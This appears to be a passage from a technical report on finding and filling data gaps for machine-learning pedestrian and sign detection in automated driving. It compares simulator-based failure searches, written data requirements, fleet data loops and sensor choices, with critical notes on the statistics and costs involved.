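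They then varied one or two factors at a time to find out what caused the failures:

| What they varied | Number of runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian type, clothing, direction and place (baseline) | 25 | The car detected both adults and children unreliably |
| Adult or child | Not given | Children consistently scored too low to trigger the brakes, while adults did better |
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 for each of four set-ups and each pedestrian type | The car failed at short distances, even with an adult |
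| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 for each pedestrian type | The car detected most adults but braked late for at least one in bright clothes, and detected children unreliably |
| 50% fog | 5 for each pedestrian type | The car missed the children every time and sometimes detected adults late |

Bennaceur and colleagues sorted the failures into three obstacles: small pedestrians, pedestrians who don't stand out from the background, and poor visibility. They then compared five remedies:

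| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| A larger version of the network | mAP rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds and the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
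| Further training with 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs), and the car stopped for every adult in the brightness tests |
| Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence in the requirements | None reported |

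The paper attributes the larger network's late braking to its extra processing time. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in 1.6 milliseconds.

The 1,000 examples of children had the largest effect, and this is the best evidence here that a shortage of data can cause a dangerous failure and that filling it can remove the failure. The evidence has three weaknesses. First, the new examples came from CARLA, the simulator that the researchers also used for testing, while COCO consists of photographs, so the network may have learned what simulated people look like as well as what children look like. Training a second copy on 1,000 simulated adults would have separated the two effects. Second, the numbers are small. If the repeat test in fog had five runs, as the original one did, then five successes out of five are compatible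 with a true success rate as low as 55%. Third, success in simulated fog doesn't establish that the car would stop in real fog.

Gentle braking worked almost as well without any new data, but it means braking on weak evidence, so a bin that the network scores at 35% would also slow the car. Unnecessary braking was one of the two main failures of the first version, yet the paper gives no rate for it with gentle braking. Two collisions in 25 runs are also compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from 1% to 26%.

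### Whether a written list would have found the same failures

A competent team would list children, short distances, clothing and fog as relevant conditions before training. The HAZOP and obstacle analyses described earlier identify most of these, and SMIRK's scenarios include people crossing from either side. REAL's experiments found no condition that would have surprised a safety engineer.

They showed which conditions mattered for this network. Clothing, for example, caused few problems with adults, while small size caused failures every time. They also showed that 50 examples were too few and 1,000 were enough, which no data requirement could have established in advance.

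But a written list would have been hard to check against the data. In COCO, everyone is labelled "person", whatever their age. To discover that the dataset had too few children, a team would have had to tag the people in its photographs by age or apparent height. Running the simulator took less effort and was a more direct way to answer the question.

The search for failures also depends on a list. REAL's program can combine only the actors, surroundings and behaviours that people put into its grammar, and PromptAttack varied only the five conditions its designers chose. If nobody thinks of wheelchair users, neither search will test for them. Engineers therefore have to name the relevant conditions whether or not they train a model first, but training one first saves them from guessing which combinations are dangerous and how many examples are enough.

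Bennaceur and colleagues did not set out to show that REAL works better than another method. They say that a stronger claim would need controlled comparisons with repeated runs, fixed test budgets, common safety measures and statistical analysis. Neither Hawkins nor Metzen and colleagues made such a comparison. Researchers could adapt the 20-team experiment suggested earlier. With the same budget, one group would use written requirements to choose new images, and the other would use the failures of a first model. Both would then train the same type of network, and an independent tester would count the unsafe conditions that remained.

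### Working from both ends

Several proposals combine the two directions. In 2021, Zhang, Albrecht and colleagues published the DDE process, a requirements engineering approach for machine learning in automated driving. Moustafa and colleagues describe it as a systematic loop of data-driven engineering and adapt it as the top-down half of their own method. Engineers build test sets from the operating domain and safety requirements, test the model, generate data for the subgroups where it performs badly, retrain it and revise the requirements. They test larger combinations of conditions only where safety depends on them.

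The bottom-up half is active learning, which selects images to add according to how uncertain the model is about them. If a detector scores one figure at 0.51 and another at 0.99, a labelled example of the first will usually teach it more. Moustafa and colleagues object that uncertainty has no connection with the operating domain, the sensors or the other safety measures in the car. Selecting by uncertainty can also miss the worst errors. A detector that has never seen a wheelchair user may score one at 0.02, which looks like a confident decision that nobody is there. Checking the data against a requirement for wheelchair users would reveal that gap. The combined method is still a concept, and the paper reports no experiments.

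*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, recommends a similar combination at an earlier stage. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that the data already exist, whereas safety engineers need to specify what to collect. The report suggests collecting a first batch, analysing how it varies, and combining the findings with an analysis of the operating domain, none of which requires a trained model. An engineer might record ten drives, notice that headlights glare on wet roads, and add that condition before the main collection begins. The report also warns that new things can enter the domain in ways that are hard to anticipate, and lists better tools for specifying data requirements as a research gap.

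Companies with large fleets often use a different loop. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers identify wrong predictions and labelling errors while the system is in use, correct the labels, retrain the model, return it to the cars and repeat the process. The researchers report that Tesla's system has taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. At Waymo, a second model flags poor driving in more than 100 million driverless miles and passes those cases to a simulator for further training.

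Like the field reports described earlier, fleet data can reveal conditions that nobody thought of, but only once the system is on the road. A company developing its first emergency brake, or fitting a new type of camera, has no such data yet. Fleet size also matters. An event that occurs once in 100 million miles would have come up about 90 times in Tesla's data, but there is roughly a one-in-three chance that it has not come up at all in Waymo's.

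Engineers can also use a written requirement as a search query for fleet data. A team that is short of 1,400 rainy night images can search the recordings for them by time, place and weather. Abbaspour and colleagues describe selection software that does this with metadata, OpenStreetMap and models that match pictures to text. The same software picks images that should improve the current model, so engineers can make both selections in one pass.

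### Choosing a remedy, early or late

The claim that early discovery saves money is plausible, but little measurement supports it. Hawkins gives no costs for any of his remedies. Bennaceur and colleagues give numbers of examples and processing times, but no labour hours or costs. Abbaspour and colleagues come closest, citing a saving of up to 33–36% in manual work when software helps people outline objects in images. That makes new data cheaper at every stage, so it doesn't favour early discovery. How much a team gains by finding a gap early depends on which remedy the gap needs.

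Filling a shortage of 1,400 rainy night images takes 47 more drives at 30 images per drive. A team that finds the shortage while its cars are still recording can change their routes and hours, but one that finds it after training has to organise a new campaign, label the images, retrain the model and repeat the tests. The weather can make the delay much longer, because a team that discovers in spring that it needs fog may have to wait until autumn. New recordings are still the best remedy for a condition that is common enough to find and safe enough to drive in, because they contain details that nobody specified.

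A simulator can produce synthetic images of a child running in front of a car at any time of year, without putting anyone in danger. A gap discovered late is therefore easier to fill with synthetic images than with real ones. REAL's 1,000 examples of children came after the failures and still worked as a remedy in the simulator, but the improvement may not carry over to the road. Moustafa and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on synthetic data may do worse in the real world, and they recommend mixing in real data. The team also still has to record some real images for testing.

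**Narrowing the operating domain** needs no images. Hawkins suggests that a finding like the haze limit could lead to a rule that the car drives itself only up to a certain level of fog. The rule can also lower the car's speed in fog. Under the earlier assumption about contrast, the detector could recognise signs up to about 46 metres away in fog with a visibility of 200 metres. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for the stop-sign car, the car can stop within that distance from 31 mph, instead of 43 mph. Such a rule works only if the car can measure the fog. Narrowing the domain makes the car less useful, but a team can do it quite late, as long as it does so before promising customers a car that drives in fog.

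Some gaps can't be closed with camera images and need another sensor, and the right one depends on the condition. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, laser scanners work by day and night but perform poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow. A scanner would therefore help an emergency brake on unlit roads but do little for it in fog. Radar copes better with fog but can't read a stop sign.

Early discovery matters most when the remedy is to add a sensor. The 11,000 images collected for the emergency brake have no matching laser readings, so a model that uses both sensors would need new recordings in all six combinations of lighting and weather, including dry daytime, where the 7,000 images had already exceeded the minimum. The manufacturer would also have to find room for the laser scanner in a car whose design may already be final. An engineer who asks before the first drive whether a camera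 can see an unlit pedestrian at 30 metres may avoid having to record all the data twice.
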